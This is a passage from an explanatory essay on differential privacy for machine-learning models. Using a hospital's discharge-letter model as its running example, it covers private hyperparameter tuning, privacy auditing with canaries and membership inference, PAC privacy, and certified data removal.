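Making every trial run private helps, but it isn't enough if the hospital then publishes the best of a fixed number of runs. Suppose each run has ε = 1 and produces either a good model or a poor one. With Bob's letters in the data, a run produces a poor model 73% of the time, and without them 27% of the time. If the hospital publishes the best of ten runs, outsiders see a poor model only when all ten were poor, which happens 4.4% of the time with Bob's letters and about twice in a million without them. Seeing a poor model therefore multiplies the odds that Bob's letters were in the data by about 22,000, which is e¹⁰. Papernot and Steinke prove that publishing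 the best of k runs can raise the privacy parameter from ε to as much as kε.

Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, remedy this by making the number of runs random. The hospital uses a randomly chosen setting for each run, then stops with a fixed probability γ. When it stops, it publishes the best result so far. If each run satisfies differential privacy with ε, the whole procedure satisfies it with 3ε, however many settings are on the list. With γ = 0.1, the hospital still does ten runs on average, but a poor model may now just mean that it stopped early. It publishes a poor model 21% of the time with Bob's letters and 3.5% of the time without them, so the odds rise by a factor of 6 instead of 22,000.

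If the hospital can name a satisfactory score beforehand and stop at the first model that reaches it, the bound on privacy loss falls to 2ε. Liu and Talwar show that a factor of two is unavoidable even in simple settings.

Papernot and Steinke extend the theorem to a family of distributions for the number of runs, with a parameter η that sets the total cost:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = (2 + \eta)\,\varepsilon$$

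Setting η = 1 gives Liu and Talwar's 3ε, and η = 0 gives 2ε. But the lower η makes the hospital more likely to stop after a single run, which may well have used a bad setting. With an average of ten runs, the chance of stopping after one run is 10% at η = 1 and 27% at η = 0.

These formulas assume δ = 0. For DP-SGD, Papernot and Steinke give a version that tracks the privacy loss in more detail, and they warn that tuning may still double or triple ε. A hospital that wants a total ε of 2 would have to train each candidate with an ε of roughly 0.7 to 1, which requires more noise in every run, including the one it keeps. *MammothDP* (2026), which describes a system for training decision trees with ε of at most 0.1, rejects private selection because it increases ε too much.

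More efficient methods exist for some cases. If there are only a few candidates, the hospital may do better to add up the privacy loss from all the runs and choose freely among them, as *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) notes. For DP-SGD, that total grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so three runs lose about 1.7 times as much privacy as one. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) tunes on a random subset of the data and extrapolates the best values to the full dataset. This takes less computing and gave consistently better results than Papernot and Steinke's method for the same privacy. Several hospitals training a model together could use *DP-Hype* (2025), in which each hospital tests the settings on its own data and they then choose by a differentially private vote.

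### Measured leakage from private tuning

Many researchers tune a private training process exhaustively but report the ε of only a single run. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), Xiang, Wang and colleagues measured how misleading this is. They repeatedly tuned image classifiers on a dataset with or without one planted record, had an adversary guess whether the record was included, and calculated the smallest ε consistent with the adversary's success.

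When each run had ε = 4 and the tuning was otherwise normal, the adversary's success implied an ε of at most about 2.1, below the 4 that a single run's guarantee allows. In the worst case, where the planted record was the only data and the adversary controlled the score used to pick the winner, it implied an ε of up to 4.68, still below the 6.79 that the general theorem allows. Reporting ε = 4 would therefore have been wrong in the worst case but probably harmless in ordinary use. Xiang and colleagues also prove tighter limits for tuning DP-SGD.

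An audit of this kind gives only a lower limit on the leakage. The reassuring result also holds only if every candidate run is private. Xiang and colleagues explain the result by noting that scoring an already protected model is post-processing, but they add that the scoring rule must be independent of the sensitive data. If the hospital scores each model on how well it completes Bob's letters, the rule doesn't meet that condition. The image selection that Wahdany and colleagues attacked had no such protection at any stage and could carry far more information than a learning rate, which helps to explain why so much leaked.

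### Choosing on other people's data

The hospital could tune its settings on public medical texts or on another hospital's letters. If none of its own patients appear in that data, the settings would have been the same whatever their records contained, so the choice reveals nothing about them. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) goes much further, training a separate network on public data to turn a noisy summary of a private dataset directly into a model's weights. Because that network learns only from public data, computing the summary is the only step that uses the private data.

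The training set and the tuning set have to cover different people, not just contain different files. If 30 of Bob's 40 letters are in the training set and the other 10 are in the tuning set, his data can influence the model through both. The same is true if he was a patient at both hospitals, or if his sister's letter in the tuning set mentions his illness. The Census Bureau's design for its 2020 files had the same limitation.

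People in the tuning set also need protection. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns each patient to a tuning group or a training group, and uses each group in a process with a patient-level ε of 1. Each patient's own letters enter only one of the two processes, so every patient has an overall ε of 1. This guarantee doesn't cover information about a patient in other patients' letters. If the tuning isn't private, patients in the tuning group have no guarantee.

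The privacy accounting for DP-SGD already covers every intermediate version of the weights, so the hospital can keep any checkpoint without further privacy loss for the training patients, provided it scores the checkpoints on other people's letters. If it scores them on the training letters, it has used those letters again and must include that use in the accounting.

### Limiting what a choice can carry

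Statisticians have a related problem when an analyst picks a hypothesis based on what a dataset shows and then tests it on the same data. The usual guarantees against false findings assume that the analyst picked the hypothesis independently of the data. Liu and Talwar point out that differential privacy helps here as well, because an analysis that barely depends on any one record can't fit the sample too closely.

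Max-information, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, measures this dependence for a whole dataset. Let D be a random dataset and D* a fresh one, drawn independently from the same population. A choice g(D) has max-information of at most b bits, up to a small failure probability β, if for every set O of pairs of a dataset and a choice

$$\Pr[(D, g(D)) \in O] \le 2^{b} \cdot \Pr[(D^{*}, g(D)) \in O] + \beta$$

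On the right-hand side, the engineers made the choice using other people's data. If b is small, any failure that is very unlikely in that case is still unlikely when they make the choice using the hospital's own letters.

An even simpler limit applies to a short list of options. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability at most p against a model trained at each of eight learning rates fixed in advance. Whichever rate is chosen based on the letters, the attack can succeed only if it would have worked for at least one of the eight, so it succeeds with probability at most 8p. If an attacker had one chance in a billion of reproducing a passage from Bob's file at each rate, tuning would raise this to at most eight in a billion.

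But if the attacker wants to know whether Bob is in the data, p is already 50% and the limit is useless. One bit is enough to answer that question, as the choice between M₀ and M₁ showed. A learning rate can't reveal the text of a discharge letter, but it can in principle reveal a diagnosis. Max-information is also defined for datasets drawn at random from a population, whereas differential privacy covers every dataset, including one with a patient as unusual as Bob.

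Whether one person's data could have changed a choice therefore matters more than how many bits the choice carries. Suppose one learning rate gets 1,716 of 2,000 test letters right and the next best gets 1,650. If only three of the test letters are about Bob, and none of his letters are in the training data, removing his letters cannot change which rate wins. The winning rate then reflects hospital letters in general, much as the smoking study's result reflects smokers in general. If the margin had been two letters, removing Bob's letters could have changed the winner.

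For most patients and most settings, the dependence is probably harmless. Tokenizers, filters and starting weights are more concerning because they can hold details about many people at once. Even for a learning rate, the hospital can't simply announce that the margin was comfortable, because the margin is also computed from the letters.

### Fixing the choices in advance

The hospital can avoid the problem by writing down the code and every setting before anyone opens the letters, much as medical researchers register a trial before it starts. It could deposit the plan with its regulator so that an outsider could check it.

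The main risk is an inaccurate model. In *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026), one method for adapting an image classifier to new pictures was 58% to 62% accurate with many combinations of settings, but less than 10% accurate with some others. *MammothDP* argues that fixed rules of thumb fail to adapt to the task. Settings borrowed from ordinary training can also be wrong for private training. Papernot and Steinke cite earlier work in which the best activation function, a basic part of a network's design, changed when the researchers trained with differential privacy.

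A fixed plan is safer when the training method has fewer settings, and *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2021) studies methods that adjust their own step size for this purpose. The plan should also cover what the hospital will do if the first attempt fails. If the hospital writes a second plan only after seeing a useless model, that plan depends on the letters. A rule set in advance, such as "if accuracy is below 70%, use these settings instead", lets the hospital count the privacy loss from both attempts and from the check between them.

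### Private fine-tuning of publicly trained models

Most developers don't train a private model from scratch. They take a model trained on public data without a privacy guarantee and fine-tune it on the sensitive records with DP-SGD. The resulting models are much more accurate. On ImageNet, fully private training reached 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) reports 86.8% at ε = 1 for a model pretrained on four billion web images.

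Let P be the public data and w₀ the weights trained on it. The guarantee compares fine-tuning on D with fine-tuning on D′, starting from the same w₀. This comparison is sound for a patient who appears only in the hospital's letters, because the letters' contents do not affect w₀. But if someone appears in P, the guarantee does not cover what the model learned from P. John Smith, for example, may appear in both P and the letters, because a local newspaper reported his accident.

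Tramèr and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't call a model privacy-preserving when only its fine-tuning was differentially private. They describe a hypothetical company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. A man called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes the sentence with his number. The company replies that his privacy is intact because the number came from a technical report on the web, not from the chat messages. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorized his phone number.

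The web contains personal information that people did not choose to publish. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of several people discussing politics in a chat room, probably unaware that anyone was recording them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines the legal and technical privacy problems of a large dataset scraped from the web.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on the number can do harm even though it was already published, because a model spreads information into new settings. Similarly, someone who collects a person's scattered details and posts them together does harm even if each was already public. They also doubt that developers can solve the problem by explaining the guarantee better, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy without having to sort their own data into two tiers.

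The argument about the label is persuasive, but it isn't a reason to avoid fine-tuning with differential privacy. A patient whose letters the hospital uses is much better off with the privacy guarantee than without it. However, the fine-tuning ε doesn't show that the whole model is anonymous.

Tramèr and colleagues also question how much the accuracy figures prove. Researchers often test private fine-tuning on images much like those in the public data. One publicly trained model, CLIP, recognised 96.2% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 without training on any of them, so fine-tuning could add little. Another such model did barely better than guessing on a set of medical images. Later work that the paper cites found reasonably high accuracy after private fine-tuning on chest X-rays, which suggests that public training transfers to medicine. But those researchers didn't train a private model from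 scratch for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the public data contributed.

The hospital could choose starting weights that carry less privacy risk, such as those of a model trained only on carefully curated text or on data whose owners agreed to its use. It could also start from VaultGemma, which has a differential privacy guarantee for its own training data. Someone who appears once in VaultGemma's data and once in the hospital's would have a total ε equal to the sum of the ε values for the two training runs. The hospital would have to accept a weaker model in return.

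### Feedback and text from earlier models

After the hospital puts its model into use, doctors accept, correct or reject its drafts, and the hospital may train the next version on their responses. If it does, a corrected draft about Carol puts her notes in the training data, even if none of her letters were in the original collection. A patient-level guarantee has to count that correction as part of her data. The correction may also depend on Bob's data, if the doctor was deleting a biopsy result that the model had wrongly taken from his file.

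Text written by an earlier model can hide this kind of dependence almost completely. Suppose the hospital trained a model on Bob's letters without differential privacy, used it to generate 10,000 fictitious letters, and trained a new model on those with ε = 0.1 for each letter. The new model's guarantee is strong only for the fictitious patients. Bob's records could have influenced all 10,000 letters, so the strongest guarantee it gives him is ε = 1,000.

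Training on fictitious letters hides the new model's dependence on the original records, but a privacy guarantee also carries over through the letters. If the hospital had trained the earlier model with a patient-level ε of 2, everything that model wrote would be post-processing. The hospital could then train the new model on the fictitious letters however it liked, and Bob's ε would still be 2, as long as nobody went back to the original records to choose the settings or pick out the most realistic letters. A second hospital that receives only the fictitious letters can't tell from reading them whether the earlier model was trained with this guarantee. It would need a record of how the first hospital trained that model.

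## Checking a training process without a full proof

Most deployed models have no formal privacy guarantee, and the hospital may decide that differential privacy would reduce accuracy too much. The hospital can still test its training process. A test can show that the process leaks at least a certain amount, but a test that finds nothing doesn't rule out a leak too small for it to detect.

### Retraining without one person

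The most direct test is to compare models trained with and without one person's data. The hospital removes everything about Bob, trains again, and checks whether the new model is just as likely to complete a sentence about him with his diagnosis. It has to repeat the full pipeline, including any step that used his letters to choose settings.

Because any two training runs differ by chance, the hospital has to train many models with Bob's letters and many without them, as Zhang and colleagues did to measure memorisation. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models trained with his letters name his diagnosis, compared with 100 of 1,000 trained without them. The ratio of 3 suggests an ε of at least ln 3, or 1.1. But at 95% confidence, the true rates could be as close as 27% and 12%, so the hospital has only shown that ε is at least 0.8. With only ten models of each kind, the hospital could show no more than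 that, even if all ten trained with his letters named the diagnosis and none of the others did.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) calls this approach classic auditing and estimates that it takes hundreds or thousands of runs. With enough runs on the most revealing pair of datasets, the audit's lower bound on ε approaches the true value. A comparison using the hospital's own letters shows only how much the process reveals about Bob in that dataset, which may be far less than ε allows.

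If fine-tuning takes an hour, 2,000 runs would take one machine 12 weeks. The hospital can use the same runs for all its patients by training each model on letters from a random half of them, though models trained on fewer letters may memorise more of each. For the largest models, even one extra run may be impractical. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* that training a modern model takes thousands of GPU days and that usually only its provider has access to the training process.

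### Estimating one person's influence

A cheaper approach is to calculate roughly how the weights would change without Bob. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, do this for linear models, which multiply each feature of a record by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights w* that minimise the total error plus a penalty on large weights. At that point, the patients' gradients and the penalty cancel out. Removing Bob upsets this balance, and one step of Newton's method approximately restores it:

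$$w^{-} = w^{*} + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here Δ is the gradient of Bob's share of the total, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how strongly the remaining data constrain the weights. The term H⁻¹Δ estimates the effect of removing his data.

For least-squares regression, the result is exactly what retraining would give. For logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, Guo and colleagues prove that the remaining imbalance is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of patients and λ is the strength of the penalty. With about 100,000 patients, this limit is 0.1 if λ is 0.01, but 1,000 if λ is 0.0001. They also show how to calculate a tighter limit from the actual data.

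Neither result holds for a large language model. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries. Such a model's error also has many low points, and retraining without Bob might lead to a different one, which a calculation around the current weights can't predict. Influence estimates may help the hospital choose which patients to test by retraining without them, but a low estimate is weak evidence that a patient is safe.

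### Planted records and audits with one training run

A canary is an artificial record planted in the training data to test whether the model reveals it. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to audit with many canaries in a single training run instead of training many models. The hospital could write 1,000 fictitious discharge letters, toss a coin for each, and train once on the real letters plus the fictitious ones whose coins came up heads. An auditor then scores every fictitious letter, for example by how much training raised its probability. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring letters were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may decline to guess about the rest.

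If the process satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1. Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses W among r guesses then obeys

$$\Pr[W \ge v] \le \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}\left(r, \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right) \ge v\right]$$

plus a small term if δ is above zero. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. An ε of 1 allows about 731 on average, and 800 would be almost impossible. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every ε below about 1.25. If 80 out of 100 guesses are right, the lower bound is just under 1, because chance plays a larger part. Since the coin tosses are independent, 1,000 canaries in one run provide nearly as much evidence as 1,000 separate runs with one canary each.

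Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, using 5,000 of the 50,000 training examples as canaries.

| Proven upper bound on ε | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries reduced the accuracy of the model with ε = 8 from 78% to 76%. These audits assumed that the auditor saw the weights after every step and could insert artificial gradients. When the auditor could only insert images and see the final model, the lower bounds were much looser. Steinke and colleagues also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the true confidence is somewhat below 95%.

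If the lower bound exceeds the proven ε, the proof or the code contains a mistake. If it is smaller, the proof may overstate ε or the audit may be too weak. Even in an idealised example with Gaussian noise and a true ε of 4.38, the best audit gave a lower bound of only 2.675. So for a model without a guarantee, the hospital can't use an audit result of 0.7 to claim that ε is small.

Some dangerous processes pass a single-run audit easily. Keinan and colleagues give three examples:

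- A process publishes one randomly chosen record in full. The auditor learns about one person and has to guess about everyone else.
- A process publishes the whole dataset with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The auditor is right 50.5% of the time on average.
- A process publishes only whether the number of patients with a disease is odd or even. This reveals Bob's diagnosis to someone who knows all the others, but the auditor doesn't know the other coin tosses.

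None of these processes has a differential privacy guarantee with a finite ε. Keinan and colleagues conclude that a single-run audit measures how well a process protects an average record from someone with partial knowledge when the output is typical. Differential privacy also covers the most exposed record, the worst output and an attacker who knows everything except that record.

The result also depends on how the canaries are written. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a Google model, Gemma 3 12B, on emails from the energy company Enron. Random strings are easy to recognise, but fine-tuning methods that adjust relatively few of a model's numbers may fail to learn them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore used a language model at a high temperature to write unusual but mostly readable emails. The fine-tuned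 model memorised these more readily than earlier kinds of canary. The hospital could plant such a letter 40 times to test the exposure of a patient with 40 letters, without exposing a real person.

Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic text. They fine-tuned a second model on text written by the first and checked whether the second model gave higher probabilities to canaries from the first model's training data. This test can detect small shifts spread over thousands of fictitious letters, even when no letter copies a canary.

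Canaries test only the steps they pass through. If the hospital adds them after it has chosen its filter, tokenizer and starting weights, the audit can't detect what those choices reveal. To test the full pipeline, the hospital has to add them before the first step that uses patients' data.

### Auditing a model after training

An outsider who receives a finished model can no longer plant test strings in its training data. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, instead use random strings that were already there, such as shortened web addresses and cryptographic hashes, which programs compute to identify files. Because the format is known, an auditor can generate any number of alternatives that were just as likely to appear. If the model consistently assigns the real string a higher probability than the alternatives,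 it learned that string in training. Rossi and colleagues found tens of thousands of suitable strings in public training collections. A hospital whose letters contain randomly generated reference numbers could use those. The test measures how well the model remembers random strings, which may differ from how well it remembers a biopsy result.

Without random strings, the auditor has to compare known training texts with other texts. If the other texts are newer, the audit has the same flaw as the membership inference tests in which attacks scored well by recognising newer text. Cebere and colleagues point out that an auditor could then wrongly conclude that even a mechanism with a constant output leaks.

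Cebere and colleagues correct for this by estimating, from each text's contents alone, how likely it is to belong to the training group. They then count only the auditor's success beyond what this estimate explains. The correction works only if the groups overlap and the estimate is sound. If every training text is obviously older than the others, the contents alone reveal which texts were used in training, and the method can't measure leakage.

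### Detection limits, bias and uncertainty

Brännvall and colleagues argue that the hospital should treat a re-identification test as a measurement. A laboratory that reports no lead in drinking water has to know the smallest amount its method would have found. Whoever tests a model should likewise try the method first on cases with known leakage, then report its detection limit (the smallest leak it reliably finds), its bias (systematic error in one direction) and its uncertainty (how much the result could vary by chance).

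In one worked example, a hospital uses a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the hospital tests 1,000 training records and the model leaks nothing, the hospital should expect one false flag. Three or more would occur by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time. Under the usual 5% rule, the hospital can therefore report a leak only if it sees at least four flags.

Suppose the attack is perfect and flags every patient whom the model exposes. The hospital would report a leak with the following probabilities.

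| Patients exposed | Probability of at least four flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

If only Bob is exposed, the test will probably miss the leak even though the attack flags him, because the hospital would expect a single flag from a safe model. Real attacks also miss some exposed patients. If the attack flags half of them, 12 patients have to be exposed for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting the leak. If it flags a tenth, 67 have to be exposed. If the hospital estimates the false positive rate from 1,000 outsiders, and the attack flags one of them, the test needs seven flags instead of four to detect a leak.

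Testing more records doesn't solve the problem. With 100,000 records, a perfect attack can detect exposure in a much smaller share of patients, but that share still amounts to about 36 people. Under the EDPB's draft, one exposed patient is enough to make the model personal data.

The hospital can use canaries to estimate what share of exposed records its attack finds, if it assumes that real patients at risk resemble the canaries. Brännvall and colleagues accept that leakage, unlike the lead in a prepared water sample, has no independent reference value. Their proposal therefore can't make a privacy test as dependable as a laboratory test, but it would stop the hospital from presenting a weak test as proof of anonymity. They also recommend fixing the attacks and thresholds beforehand, since trying several and reporting the most reassuring result would bias the findings. To decide whether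 to release the model, the hospital could compare the upper end of the uncertainty range, rather than the best estimate, with the highest leakage it would accept.

### One patient, and weights that nobody can recall

A low average success rate for attacks is weak evidence that Bob's record is safe. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack identified only 4% of training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

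Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that the model exposes Bob, and its attack catches half of all exposed patients. If a single test of his record doesn't flag him, the chance falls only to about 5%. The hospital can get more evidence by retraining. If the attack fails against Bob in 300 independently trained models, its success rate against him is probably below 1%. But the retraining has to resemble the released model's training, and the result covers only that attack.

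This matters most for published weights. Suppose a model exposes 20 of the 1,000 patients tested, and the best attack today finds a tenth of those 20. The test will flag fewer than four patients about two times in three, so the hospital will probably publish. If someone later develops an attack that finds 90% of exposed patients, it will identify about 18 of the 20 from copies of the published weights. Repeating the test every year would reveal the mistake, but the hospital couldn't recall those copies.

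### Fisher information loss and PAC privacy

Some formal measures are less strict than differential privacy but still limit what an attacker can infer. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, measure how sensitive a noisy model is to small changes in a record. If f(D) is the result of training and the hospital adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the Fisher information loss η is

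$$\eta = \frac{\lVert J_f \rVert}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{z}) \ge \frac{1}{\eta^{2}}$$

J_f contains the derivatives of the result with respect to the data, and ẑ is an attacker's estimate of one value in the record. Suppose the hospital publishes the mean age of 100 patients with noise of half a year. Changing Bob's age by one year moves the mean by 0.01 years, so η is 0.02. An attacker's estimate of his age has a standard deviation of at least 50 years, even if the attacker knows the other 99 ages. After 100 independent releases of this kind, η is 0.2 and this minimum falls to five years.

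The limit applies only to unbiased estimates, which are right on average whatever Bob's true age is. Someone who ignored the release and guessed 50 for every adult would usually be off by much less than 50 years. Hannun and colleagues acknowledge that biased estimates can vary less. The limit therefore doesn't cover an attacker who starts with a good guess, as most attackers would.

The measure's main advantage is that the hospital can calculate it for each patient and find the most exposed ones, whereas differential privacy gives one limit for everybody. The practical formulas in the paper are for linear models with added noise.

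Fisher information loss still relies on the independence assumption, because its derivatives measure how the result changes when Bob's record changes and the training process stays the same. If the hospital calculates η from its actual letters and then adds just enough noise to protect the most exposed patient, the amount of noise depends on that patient, which is the same reason individual differential privacy failed.

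PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, which Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed in 2023, assumes that the dataset is a random draw from a known distribution instead of covering every possible dataset. For example, the hospital might train on a secret random half of its patients. It simulates many such draws, runs training on each, and measures how much the results vary. It then adds enough noise to limit the mutual information, which is the average amount that the output reveals about the draw. If this is at most 0.01 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), an attacker who has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether Bob is in the chosen half can raise that chance to at most about 57%.

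The hospital doesn't need to prove how its training program works, but it does have to run the program many times. Large networks can end up with very different weights after each run, so the added noise might make the networks useless. The guarantee also depends on the attacker being as uncertain as the distribution implies. If the hospital trains on all its patients, it makes no secret draw, so it would have to assume a distribution of possible patients. An average over that distribution could hide the risk to a rare patient like Bob.

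PAC privacy doesn't remove the independence assumption either. If engineers choose the settings using the actual draw and keep them fixed in the simulations, the measured variation leaves out what those settings reveal about the draw. The hospital can include this by choosing the settings again in every simulated run. But the amount of noise still depends on the whole pool of patients, and the guarantee for the random half doesn't cover what that amount reveals about the pool.

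### Unlearning and certified removal

When Bob asks for erasure, the hospital can try to produce the model it would have had without his data. Exact unlearning requires retraining at least part of the model. The hospital can reduce the retraining by training separate parts on different patients' data, so that it only has to retrain Bob's part, though Brännvall and colleagues note that this lowers accuracy on complex tasks.

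Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Guo and colleagues define certified removal to state how close the result must come. Let A be the training process, D the data, x Bob's record, and M the removal procedure. Then M satisfies certified removal with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[M(A(D), D, x) \in S]}{\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in S]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

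If ε is small, someone who sees only the new model can hardly tell whether the hospital removed Bob's record or never used it. A differentially private training process satisfies this definition of certified removal without changing the weights. But certified removal does not imply differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records and compares new cases with them. Deleting Bob's record from it achieves certified removal with ε = 0, but the model still contains the other patients' records in full.

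A model with nearly the right weights can still reveal that a removed record was in its training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless the training data included a particular record. If removal shrinks that weight only to 0.001, the model is almost identical to a retrained one, but the nonzero weight still reveals the record's presence. Their method therefore adds a random term to the training objective to hide the error left by the Newton step. The hospital has to add this term when it first trains the model, before anyone asks for erasure. The upper bound on the remaining error grows with each removal, so the hospital eventually has to retrain.

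The guarantee holds A fixed, so it also relies on the independence assumption. If Bob's letters influenced the choice of settings, the procedure can reproduce the model those settings would have given without his data, but not the model the hospital would have built had he never been a patient. The guarantee also doesn't protect him from someone who kept the old weights. With the Newton method, that person can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get H⁻¹Δ, the estimated effect of removing his record.

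For large networks, developers often use approximate methods that lack such a proof and check them with membership inference. Brännvall and colleagues cite experiments showing that the usual tests overestimate the protection, because an attack tailored to each record works considerably better than one that treats all records alike. A hospital testing whether Bob's data is gone also has the problem of drawing a conclusion about one person.

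Removal can also harm the patients who remain. In another experiment that Brännvall and colleagues describe, researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained the model from scratch. Some records that had been safe became exposed, probably because they were now the most unusual ones left. With two approximate removal methods, leakage increased for more than half of the remaining records. After erasing Bob's data, the hospital would therefore have to test the new model for everyone else.
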